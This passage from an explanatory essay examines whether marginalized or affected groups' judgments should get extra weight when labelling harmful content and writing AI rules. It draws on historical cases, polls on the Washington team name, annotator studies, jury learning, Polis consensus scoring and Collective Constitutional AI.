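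Internalized oppression would mostly lead people to overlook harms, so it gives a developer more reason to doubt an answer of "harmless" than one of "harmful". Suppose disabled judges report 80% of real harms and raise false alarms in 30% of harmless cases. A report of harm from them multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7, and a report of no harm divides the odds by 3.5. If internalized oppression lowers the share of real harms they report to 60%, the first factor falls by a quarter, to 2, and the second falls by half, to 1.75.

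A developer could easily misuse this by treating disabled judges as experts when they see harm and as victims of prejudice when they don't. It would then get the same answer whatever the judges said. It should discount answers of "harmless" only if it has independent evidence that these judges miss harms, such as their ratings of jokes whose effects it already knows.

### Abolition and the problem of looking only at winners

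Philosophers sometimes use history, in place of experiments, to test whose moral judgment was better. In her 2014 lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, Elizabeth Anderson asks how British society came to see that it had been wrong about slavery. She argues that power biases moral thinking. People who can ignore others' complaints, she says, tend to confuse what they want with what is right, and argument alone rarely changes their minds.

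In her account, the correction came from contention, her term for the many ways people press claims against others, from petitions and boycotts to escape and revolt. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in 1789 and toured Britain to promote it. In December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and then rebelled. The colonial authorities executed more than 300 of them. British campaigners used reports of these reprisals in their case against the planters, and more than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833.

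Resistance exerted pressure and also provided evidence. Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people were content, which was hard to maintain after a rebellion on this scale. After emancipation, freed people did not take the bloody revenge that planters had warned of. Abolitionists who had promised that free labor would produce more sugar were also wrong, because many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves and Jamaican sugar production fell.

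The case is strong evidence that a society makes moral mistakes when it shuts out the people it wrongs. It is much weaker evidence about how to weight votes. Enslaved people had no votes, so giving their votes extra weight would have changed nothing. They and their allies also won by changing other people's minds and making themselves harder to ignore, which is closer to inclusion than to extra weight.

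Abolition is also a problematic example because people remember movements that won and whose cause nearly everyone now accepts. Suppose 100 outvoted groups made moral complaints and the majority later came to agree with 20 of them. Someone who studies only those 20 will find that the outvoted group was right every time. If only 20 of the other 80 complaints were justified, outvoted groups were actually right 40% of the time. The famous victories are all cases where the majority missed a wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often outvoted groups raise false alarms.

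Winning a political campaign is not a reliable sign of being right. American women, most of whom could not vote, led much of the campaign to ban alcohol, and many spoke from experience of drunken and violent husbands. The ban took effect in 1920, but the country repealed it in 1933 with help from other women, whose organization claimed more than a million members. The first campaigners knew a great deal about what drink did to families, but this didn't make them right about the remedy.

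People today judge past movements by standards that the successful movements helped to create. This hardly casts doubt on the case against slavery, but it makes history a weaker guide to unresolved disputes.

### The Massachusetts referendum of 1895

A vote that included a marginalized group is more like the developer's problem. In 1895, Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on whether women should be able to vote in town and city elections. Women could already vote for school committees, and the state let them vote in the referendum too.

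About 87,000 men voted yes and 187,000 voted no. Among women, about 22,200 voted yes and 861 voted no. The proposal lost by a wide margin, though 96% of the women who voted supported it. To reverse the result, each woman's vote would have had to count about 4.7 times as much as a man's.

But the suffrage side's figure of 96% came from only about 4% of the women eligible to vote in the referendum. In *Why Women Do Not Wish the Suffrage* (1903), the minister Lyman Abbott put the number of eligible women at 575,000 and concluded that about 96% of them were either opposed to voting or indifferent to it.

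Neither figure shows what most women thought. A woman who wanted the vote might have stayed at home because she had not registered, her husband objected, or the result was not binding. Some of the women who campaigned against suffrage had advised others not to take part, since it was awkward to vote against women voting. Other non-voters may have had no strong opinion. The women who voted were those who cared most, and they had probably discussed the question most with other women.

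Pearlman and Williams's duty to defer depends on a consensus, and here a man could have found one either for or against suffrage. A standpoint theorist could say that the 22,200 women who voted yes had achieved a standpoint and the rest hadn't. That may be true of many of them, but voting yes can't prove it. Some women who organized against suffrage had also spent years thinking about women's position in society.

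Extra weight has a similar problem. A multiplier of five would have passed the proposal, but only by amplifying the influence of the few women who turned up. If most of the absent women were opposed, the multiplier would have given women as a group something they didn't want. The ten disabled people who judged the joke all agree, but they also chose to sign up for the work, so they raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

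Many people now think that the yes voters were right whatever the other women wanted, because those who didn't want to vote could have stayed at home. This argument is about rights and would hold even if women knew no more about the subject than men did.

### The Washington football team's name

For decades the football team in Washington, D.C., was called the Redskins, a word that many dictionaries describe as offensive. The National Congress of American Indians, the largest organization of tribal governments, had long opposed the name. The team's owner replied that most Native Americans didn't mind it, and polls supported him.

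| | 2004 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | National Annenberg Election Survey | *The Washington Post* | Fryberg and colleagues |
| Native American participants | 768 | 504 | 1,021 |
| Method | Telephone | Telephone | Online |
| Found the name offensive | 9% | 9% | 49% |
| Not bothered by it | 90% | 90% | 38% |

The first two polls asked people whether, as Native Americans, they found the name offensive or weren't bothered by it. *Unpacking the Mascot Debate*, by Stephanie Fryberg and colleagues, offered a range of answers, including a neutral one, and 13% of its participants were neutral.

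The gap is far too large to be chance, but it has several possible explanations. Some people may not like to tell a stranger on the telephone that something bothers them. "Doesn't it bother you" is also a mild phrase that could suit someone who dislikes the name but has more serious worries. Opinion may have changed in four years, though it had barely moved in the previous twelve. Finally, the telephone polls used random samples of the population, usually the better method, whereas people who join online panels may differ from those who don't.

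All three surveys relied on respondents to identify themselves as Native American. Critics of the earlier polls argued that many of these respondents had only a distant connection to a tribe. Fryberg and colleagues found that the connection mattered. Among people who often took part in tribal cultural practices, 67% found the name offensive. But the *Post* reported similar answers across age, income, political party and distance from a reservation, so a weak connection to Native life probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the surveys' results.

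The most engaged people don't necessarily know best. They may know more about the word's history or have heard it more often as an insult, but strong identification can also affect judgment in other ways. In the original Marley study, Black students whose racial identity mattered more to them saw more racism, while white students whose racial identity mattered more saw less. Since these effects ran in opposite directions, stronger identification can't have made both groups more accurate.

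### What each approach would have advised

Suppose a developer wants to label the team's name as offensive or not, and asks 100 Native Americans and 900 other people. The 900 split 500 to 400 for "not offensive". The advice it gets depends on which Native Americans it asks:

| Answers of the 100 Native judges | Deference | Votes each would need for "offensive" to win |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2004 and 2016 polls: 9 offensive, 90 not | "Not offensive" | No number is enough |
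| As in the 2020 study: 49 offensive, 38 not, 13 neutral | No consensus, so no duty to defer | More than 9.1 |
| As among the most engaged in 2020: 67 offensive, at most 33 not | Perhaps "offensive", depending on what counts as a consensus | About 3 or fewer |

Applied to the earlier polls, both deference and extra weight would have supported the team's owner. Anyone who recommends these rules has to accept that they will sometimes favor the answer activists oppose. The developer could instead defer to the National Congress of American Indians, whose members had at least discussed the question together. But tribal leaders are not a random sample of Native Americans either, and elite capture is a risk with them too.

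Selection by experience would be more precise than either. Under Cardiff University's argument, the developer would look for people who had been called the word or had attended games where fans wore imitation headdresses, and ask them what happened, rather than select people just because their Native identity was important to them. Some people with relevant experience would not be Native American, such as a teacher who had seen how a similar mascot affected students at their school.

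If the question is whether the name demeans particular people, Borman's view gives a different answer again. Nine percent of Native American adults is well over 100,000 people, and the other 91% have no authority to say that those people don't feel demeaned. The feelings of the 9% would still have to be weighed against the attachment that fans, some of them Native American, have to the name.

People can also be harmed by something that doesn't offend them. In *Of Warrior Chiefs and Indian Princesses* (2008), Fryberg and other colleagues showed Native American students images of mascots or other popular images of Native people. These students then reported lower self-esteem or thought less of their communities than students who had seen no such images. The experiments were small and measured only immediate effects, but counting how many people were offended would not have revealed those effects.

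## Extra weight for affected groups in labelling harmful content

To give affected people's labels extra weight, a developer has to know which labels are theirs, but many datasets don't record this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half (78) had no reported information about who the annotators were. Only seven had information about annotators' earlier experience of the subject, social media or online abuse. When annotators disagreed, the makers of 48 datasets kept the majority's answer.

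### How majority labels erase dissent

If a developer stores only the majority's answer, the other answers are missing from testing as well as training. A program that always matches the majority gets a perfect score, and the score doesn't show that 38 of 100 people disagreed. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) cite a program for detecting toxic comments that scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 when researchers took account of annotators outside the majority.

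Keeping every label helps, but a program trained to minimize its average error will still mostly learn the views of the largest group. Some groups are also rare among annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on aging can differ from those of crowd workers, who are mostly younger.

Extra weight has no effect if nobody from the affected group has rated the text. The joke about disabled people had 100 judges, but five is more typical. If 10% of annotators are disabled and the developer assigns five to each text at random, 59% of texts get no disabled annotator and another 33% get exactly one. Giving that one annotator four votes would let her tie with the other four, so a slip by one person could matter a great deal.

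### Disagreement as evidence

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) calls the unjustified suppression of relevant disagreement "perspectival homogenization". Developers often assume that disagreement matters only on subjective questions, where fairness may require them to include different values. On factual questions, they treat it as noise.

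Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is evidence on factual questions too. They imagine someone testing an AI system who notices that one of its answers creates a privacy risk, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. The other testers don't know about these datasets and see no problem, so a majority vote discards her correct judgement.

Disagreement is also evidence about how far to trust a judgment. Someone who is confident that a filter catches hate speech should become less confident on learning that a well-informed colleague doubts it. This is a good reason to record the 38 votes against the joke, but not yet a reason to give any of them extra weight, because disagreement alone should make both sides less confident. To know which side to favor, the developer has to find out why they disagree. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore suggest asking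 annotators for their reasons and letting those who disagree respond to one another. A judgment should then lose weight if the reasons for it are bad, and gain weight if people reach it independently through different good arguments.

Some proponents of standpoint theory object to treating a demographic category as a standpoint, because the theory holds that a standpoint has to be developed. If the majority has outvoted the annotators who have a relevant standpoint, hiring more members of their group won't help unless the new people have had a chance to develop it too. Suppose three of the ten disabled judges have spent years discussing condescending praise with other disabled people, and only those three object to a post that calls a wheelchair user an inspiration for going shopping. The developer hires ten more disabled judges who have never discussed the subject, and none of them objects.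 The share of disabled judges who object falls from 30% to 15%, so a multiplier for disabled judges mostly adds votes for "harmless". The developer may also believe, wrongly, that it has done enough to include disabled people.

Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, who are more likely to have the standpoint. But Táíwò's worry about elite capture applies to them.

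### Annotators' identities and beliefs

The best-known experiments on whose labels count date from 2021 to 2023 and used language models that are now far out of date. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans, 85% of them white and 13% Black, to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, including one whose author preferred not to have Black doctors. Five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five merely contained swearing. The annotators also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

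Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated these posts. Offensiveness ratings were much more strongly related to annotators' beliefs than to their race. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate the posts as less offensive (r = −0.51), and these scores accounted statistically for about 26% of the variation in ratings. Race accounted for about 1%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1.

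In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators for each post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, though the relationship was weaker.

A developer that weights annotators by their beliefs instead of their race comes close to choosing the labels itself. People who deny that racism is common will naturally hesitate to call a post racist, so questions about beliefs partly measure the same thing as the ratings. Weighting by belief may be acceptable if the developer has already decided what counts as racism and wants annotators to apply its decision, but not if it is trying to find out what counts as racism.

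Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings given by those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

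### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues' method, jury learning, lets a developer decide openly whose judgments count. They used a dataset in which 17,280 annotators had rated 107,620 comments, with five annotators per comment, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4. They trained a program to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, or four disabled people and eight others if the dataset records disability. The program draws 100 matching juries, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

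Jury learning avoids the problem of small panels because the program can estimate what people would have said about comments they never saw. It also made prediction errors more equal between Black and white annotators. A conventional program was off by an average of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators, while jury learning was off by 0.65 and 0.60.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyze 16 of the designs. Compared with the original pool of annotators, which was 74% white, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the conventional program's verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. Two annotators chosen at random disagreed more often about the comments with reversed verdicts (46.4% of the time) than about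 the other comments (37.2%).

The choice of jurors may not account for all of the 13.6%. The researchers compared the juries with a different program, not with the same program using a jury that matched the original pool, so some verdicts may have changed only because the software was different. The figure also doesn't measure whether the new verdicts were better. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist program, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

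When the moderators explained why they gave some groups more say, seven cited relevant knowledge or experience, six cited marginalization or past harm, and four said the sample comments targeted the group. These reasons roughly match the arguments from knowledge, injustice and stakes, and a single allocation of seats combines them. The allocation also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that if every perspective gets equal weight, splitting one into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer that gave two seats to disabled people could give them four by listing deaf people and wheelchair users separately.

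### Predicting the targeted group's judgment

A developer may not recognize whom a comment insults, and may pick jurors who will confirm its opinion. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, use a program to make this choice instead. It predicts which group a text targets, and a second program predicts how annotators from that group would rate the text. They argue that members of the group are usually well placed to say whether a text harms them, both because it affects them most and because they are likely to have the most relevant experience. Only their experience is a reason to think that their judgments are more accurate.

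Using the same dataset as Gordon and colleagues, they reduced the average error in predicting a targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points. The first step, identifying the targeted group, was less reliable. On 100 texts that the researchers checked by hand, the program named exactly the right group or groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. When it missed a targeted group, the text was most often about race. A weighting rule based on these guesses would sometimes give the deciding votes to the wrong people.

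Fleisig and colleagues propose using the program more cautiously, to flag texts where the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority and send them to human moderators. They say predictions are no substitute for recruiting members of the group. They also expect difficulty with texts that set two groups against each other, such as the preacher's post about gay sex, where each group might claim to be under attack.

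### How well demographic traits predict labels

The two teams' results also show how much a program gains from knowing an annotator's demographic traits. The table gives the average error, in points on the scale from 0 to 4, in predicting one person's rating of one comment:

| What the program knew besides the text | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
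| Race | – | 0.88 |
| Whether the person thinks toxic posts are a problem | – | 0.87 |
| Several demographic traits | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Several traits, plus answers about online experience and opinions | – | 0.69 |
| Several traits, plus who the person is, learned from their other ratings | 0.61 | – |

Race alone did not reduce the error at all. Several traits together reduced it by about a tenth, and information about the individual reduced it much further. (Fleisig and colleagues got no benefit from identifying individual annotators, probably because their program made poor use of that kind of information.)

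Later work with newer language models supports this. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn an individual's labelling habits fairly well from examples, but did not learn demographic patterns that carried over to new people. They concluded that developers can't expect a model to predict annotators' labels from demographic traits alone.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyzed labels of sexism in tweets. Differences between the tweets explained 92% of the variation, leaving 8% for demographic traits and random error together. The annotator's gender made no significant difference. But for annotators from Africa, the odds of calling a tweet sexist were about one-seventeenth of those for the comparison group. A trait can therefore matter a great deal for some annotators even if traits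 explain little of the variation overall.

Which group is more likely to label content harmful can also depend on the material. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, annotators further to the political right were more likely to call a post hate speech. The association was weak, at 0.17 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Sap and colleagues, by contrast, had found conservatives less likely to call anti-Black posts racist.

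*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), however, reports that ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarized labels in datasets of toxicity and hate speech, and that the pattern for ethnicity was strongest for African American annotators. Only Sap and colleagues' dataset lacked the pattern for ethnicity.

These findings are compatible, because groups can differ on average even when their members' ratings largely overlap. In the Cornell study, disabled and non-disabled people's average ratings of ableist comments were only about half a standard deviation apart. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen disabled rater will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-disabled one about 65% of the time. The gap matters when a developer compares averages, but disability alone is a poor predictor of how one annotator will rate a comment.

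Demographic traits are therefore a reasonable basis for recruiting annotators and for checking whether a program fits some groups worse than others. Wu and Bodhwani take a similar view, and warn against assuming that everyone with the same demographic label shares one viewpoint. The traits are a weak basis for giving a particular person four votes. One alternative is to group annotators by how they answer. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), this led to better predictions than either majority labels or a separate model for each annotator. Grouping by answers wouldn't require anyone to disclose a disability, but the people in a group may just as easily share a mistake as an insight.

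### Accuracy without an answer key

None of these results shows whether affected people judge harm more accurately, because a low error means only that a program predicted what people said.

Even a complete lack of association between group and answers would not show that two groups are equally accurate. Suppose half of a set of jokes are harmful, and disabled judges correctly label 80% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, while other judges correctly label 60% of each. Both groups then call exactly half the jokes harmful, so a judge's group doesn't predict how often she will call a joke harmful. But if the judges' mistakes are independent, each disabled judge's vote should count about 3.4 times as much as a non-disabled judge's. A group could also call far more jokes harmful than others do without being more accurate.

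The ratings of the people a text targets settle whether it offends them, so a developer can test the predictions of Fleisig and colleagues' program by asking more members of the group. The developer has no such test for whether the text is wrong, or harmful enough to remove.

Sap and colleagues' posts in African American English come closer to having a correct rating, since few people would defend calling them offensive. Black annotators rated these posts about as offensive as white annotators did, though they should have an advantage here if they know the dialect better. Together with the small difference on the anti-Black posts, this suggests that Black annotators have at most a slight advantage in noticing harm and none in avoiding false alarms. The evidence is weak, because there were only five posts of each kind and the researchers chose them.

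There is better evidence that relevant knowledge reduces false alarms. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to find a text offensive if the researchers told them that it was in African American English or that its author was probably Black. They also cite a 2016 study in which less experienced annotators called more posts hate speech than experienced ones did. A developer that expects knowledgeable annotators always to report more harm may therefore choose the wrong annotators.

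### Less weight for judgments far from the consensus

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does the opposite of giving outvoted people extra weight. The method is meant to produce reward models that reflect the preferences of particular countries. The paper calls these countries minorities because existing models mostly reflect American and British opinion, though the seven it studies include Canada and Australia as well as Chile and South Africa.

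They start with a global reward model, trained on broad preference data. When an annotator from Chile prefers one answer and the global model gives the other a higher score, the annotator's judgment gets a weight of e^(−d/β), where d is the gap between the two scores and β controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. When the two agree, the weight is 1. In a fuller version, they first remove most of the judgments that agree with the global model, because these add nothing to what it already captures.

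In the joke example, if the global model's scores fit a vote of 62 to 38 for telling the joke, the gap is about 0.49. With β at 1, a judgment against telling it gets a weight of 0.61, which is 38 divided by 62. Each minority judgment counts for less as the majority grows, so a vote of 90 to 10 would have given a weight of 0.11.

The researchers reason that a small disagreement probably reflects a subtle but real cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an annotator's error. They also want to avoid a model skewed toward a country's most extreme preferences. They don't assume that the global model is correct, and they accept that large disagreements can be genuine.

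They tested the models on choices by other annotators from the same countries:

| Training method | Choices predicted correctly | Choices predicted correctly where annotators disagreed with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments weighted equally | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Less weight for larger disagreements | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| The same, after filtering and tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |
| More weight for larger disagreements | 56.6% | 46.7% |

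The full method did slightly better than equal weights, but reducing the weights alone did slightly worse. With a second, larger reward model, reducing the weights alone gave 63.0% against 62.9% for equal weights, and the full method did worse than either. Amplifying dissent as such, shown in the last row, made the model better at predicting the dissenting choices but worse at predicting the countries' choices as a whole.

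The argument about errors is sound if large disagreements are mostly careless slips. But if the global model consistently misses something, the largest disagreements may be the cases where annotators noticed it, and the method would discount those cases most. Oh and colleagues set each weight from the global model's scores alone, without checking whether other annotators from the same country agree. That check would help, because ten disabled judges are unlikely to have all slipped in the same direction.

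### Asking annotators to reflect

Reasons can sometimes show whether an unusual judgment is a mistake or an insight. For *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to describe their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a luxury skin product. Afterwards they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had shaped their reaction, and wrote a short explanation. The researchers later interviewed five of them.

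People often drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman and to the skin product as a Black person, so giving her extra weight for either category alone would have missed part of her reasoning. She also said she tends to overlook the needs of disabled people, and a white man said he sometimes finds it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

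Some people also changed their minds. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. A developer who stored only her rating would have recorded an opinion she was about to abandon. Her explanation is useful even if her rating gets no extra weight, because anyone can reread the advertisement and check whether she is right.

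Some explanations were less useful. One worker wrote only "Women", and another liked a line about flawless skin because she was unhappy with her own, which has little bearing on whether the advertisement is fair. Some workers found it painful to recall discrimination or awkward to admit to privilege. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds after just reading the texts twice. It also didn't test whether the later judgments were more accurate.

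The task covered two texts and took 32 minutes on average, which at £9 an hour came to nearly £5 per person. At that rate, five annotators for each of the 107,620 comments in Gordon and colleagues' dataset would cost about £1.3 million, though later texts would take less time because people would describe themselves only once. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for important or morally complicated cases. A developer could start with the texts that most divide its annotators, but it would also need to sample some on which they agree, in case the annotators included nobody who would have objected.

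## Extra weight for small groups in writing rules for AI

A developer can ask the public which rules its system should follow, instead of paying annotators to judge one joke after another. A single rule against jokes that demean disabled people would cover thousands of cases, so the people who choose the rules have far more influence than any one annotator. The best-documented public exercise of this kind, in 2023, used a voting measure that can give small groups a great deal of extra weight, though not because they are marginalized.

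### Multiplying agreement across groups

The measure comes from Polis, an online platform for discussions among very large numbers of people (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. The software then places people who voted alike near one another on a map and divides the map into clusters. *Opinion Groups*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes these clusters as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other.

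To score a statement, Polis works out the share of each group's votes that are "agree" and multiplies the shares together. The result is called group-informed consensus. The software also adds one to each group's count of agreements and two to its count of votes, so that a group that hasn't voted starts at one half, but this hardly matters once many people have voted. Suppose there is one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on three statements:

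| Statement | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 74% | 0.16 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| C | 37% | 100% | 43% | 0.37 |

Statement A is the most popular but has the lowest score. Even if all 900 people in the large group supported it, its score would rise to only 0.20.

The small group's extra weight varies by statement. One more supporter of A in the small group raises the score by 0.8/100, which is 36 times as much as the 0.2/900 from one more in the large group. For B, the ratio is 9. In general, the ratio equals the number of supporters in the large group divided by the number in the small one, so the small group's extra weight is greatest for statements that few of its members like. If each member of the small group instead had a fixed number of votes, that number would have to be more than 4.5 for B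 to beat A.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the measure is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority", and that a single small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low. The measure can also favor a statement that most people don't support, as when C beats B.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues explain why in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026). If the total number of supporters is fixed, the product is highest when equal numbers come from each group, whatever the sizes of the groups. In their example, the groups make up 70% and 30% of the participants, and 60% of all participants support a statement. The statement scores 0.36 if 60% of each group support it, but 0.43 if everyone in the small group and 43% of the large group do.

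### Opinion groups are not marginalized groups

Polis groups participants by how they vote, not by whether they are marginalized. Suppose 1,000 people fall into opinion groups of 650 and 350, and 100 of them are disabled. All the disabled participants oppose a statement that everyone else supports. If disabled people make up a tenth of each group, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If all 100 are in the smaller group, the score is 1 × 250/350, or 0.71. The votes on this statement are the same in both cases, but the disabled participants' influence depends on how they voted on other subjects.

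A small group of rich and powerful people who vote alike would get the same leverage. If Polis had existed in 1833, it might have given British slaveholders an opinion group of their own. The measure is meant to find statements that people with different outlooks can accept, so it does not rest on the claim that marginalized people know more or that others have unjustly discounted their testimony.

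An epistemic argument might support something similar. People who usually vote alike may share the same mistakes, so agreement between groups can be better evidence than agreement within one. This is a reason to value agreement between the groups, but it doesn't make the smaller group more likely to be right. The argument also assumes that the statements can be true or false, but many express what people want.

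A developer could choose the groups itself. Blair and colleagues describe Remesh, a platform that typically uses groups specified in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. It scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. The choice of groups can matter more than the choice between this rule and multiplication. In the joke example, suppose the 100 judges vote on a rule against such jokes and on a rule allowing them, and that their votes follow their earlier answers:

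| Groups | Score for a rule against the jokes | Score for a rule allowing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten disabled judges and 90 others | 1 × 0.31 = 0.31 | 0 × 0.69 = 0 |
| Two groups of 50, each split 31 to 19 for allowing them | 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.14 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38 |

The rule against the jokes wins in the first row and loses in the second, and would do the same under Remesh's method. Grouping by disability does give disabled people extra weight because of who they are. The developer would then have to justify dividing people by disability rather than, say, religion, and would face the same difficulties as with any weighting by identity.

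Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of people rather than relying on a single clustering. For every other statement, they divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't, measure how well the statement being scored does with both sides, and average the results. In their tests on a French presidential election and on Polis discussions, the scores were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own. But the method still rewards agreement across differences of opinion, whether or not those differences are related to disadvantage.

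A platform's designers also decide what counts as a good outcome for everyone who uses it. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the organization behind Polis, argues that technologists who offer to save democracy with AI also produce a particular idea of what democracy is. A measure that rewards common ground suits people who want a shared rule, but it is less useful to a small group whose main complaint is that most people have not yet understood what is wrong.

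### A constitution written by the public

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but could not match it by race because the survey company did not offer that category. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilot participants without that knowledge submitted many irrelevant or confused statements.

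The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and others they considered unsuitable, which left 275. The researchers ranked these by group-informed consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. The researchers then combined similar statements and turned them into 75 principles.

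Polis found two opinion groups, so a statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of the votes in each group were "agree". If support was equal in both groups, it had to be about 85%. The groups had 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid entries. If everyone had voted on every statement, about 110 people, a tenth of the participants, could have kept out a statement that everyone else supported, but only if all of them were in the smaller group.

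*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI training, describes this process as "a kind of rule by the majority". Principles did need majority support, but a simple majority was far from enough to pass one. The high cutoff gave small groups some power to block principles but almost none to propose them. Even if every member of one group wanted a principle, it still needed the agreement of nearly three-quarters of the other group.

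It also kept out the most divisive questions. There was not enough support across the groups for the statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, or for the statement that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. In the joke example, a rule against the jokes and a rule allowing them would both fall far below 0.723, so the constitution would include neither and the model would have to work from more general principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

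A footnote in the researchers' paper says that people "disproportionately harmed are well-placed to recognize harms". But the researchers did not use this as a reason to give those people extra weight, and they point out that every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same project, says that the team considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but chose a representative sample instead. Any extra influence marginalized people had therefore came from the way Polis grouped the votes.

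### What small groups gained and lost

The public constitution addressed disabled people's needs more specifically than Anthropic's own constitution did. Participants submitted three statements asking for AI to be accessible to disabled people or to understand them, and the researchers combined these into a principle. The principle passed because it was popular in both opinion groups, not because disabled people's votes counted for more.

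The researchers trained two language models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues think the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Both models are now long out of date. The test also measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information, so it can't show whether disabled people would approve of the model's answers.

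Other groups lost protections. The company's constitution had four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, and another that mentioned microaggressions. The public constitution has no equivalent of any of these. The researchers had offered participants a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives and another saying that AI "should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", but neither is among the 75 principles. The company's staff had considered the interests of people from other cultures without consulting them. The public exercise was more democratic for Americans, but all the participants were American adults, so most of the people the four principles protected had no vote.

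A principle may also have little effect after it passes. If few training prompts involve disability, the principle on accessibility will rarely make a difference. Anthropic says training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts.

### Asking the people affected

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) warns of a high risk of hermeneutical injustice if only dominant groups write the rules for AI. These groups may lack the concepts to recognize what is wrong with an answer, and may treat their own view as neutral. As a remedy, the paper suggests involving "a diverse and representative sample of the populace" and cites Collective Constitutional AI as an example.

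A representative sample only partly solves this problem. A disabled participant could submit the statement "AI should not call us inspiring for doing ordinary things", putting the objection in their own words, which a form with fixed questions wouldn't allow. But many people may not see the point and vote "pass", which lowers the share who agree just as much as a vote against. The sample may also include few people who do see the point. Even if all 38,252 votes had been on the 275 statements that survived moderation, those statements would have averaged only 139 votes each. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have cast one or two of them.

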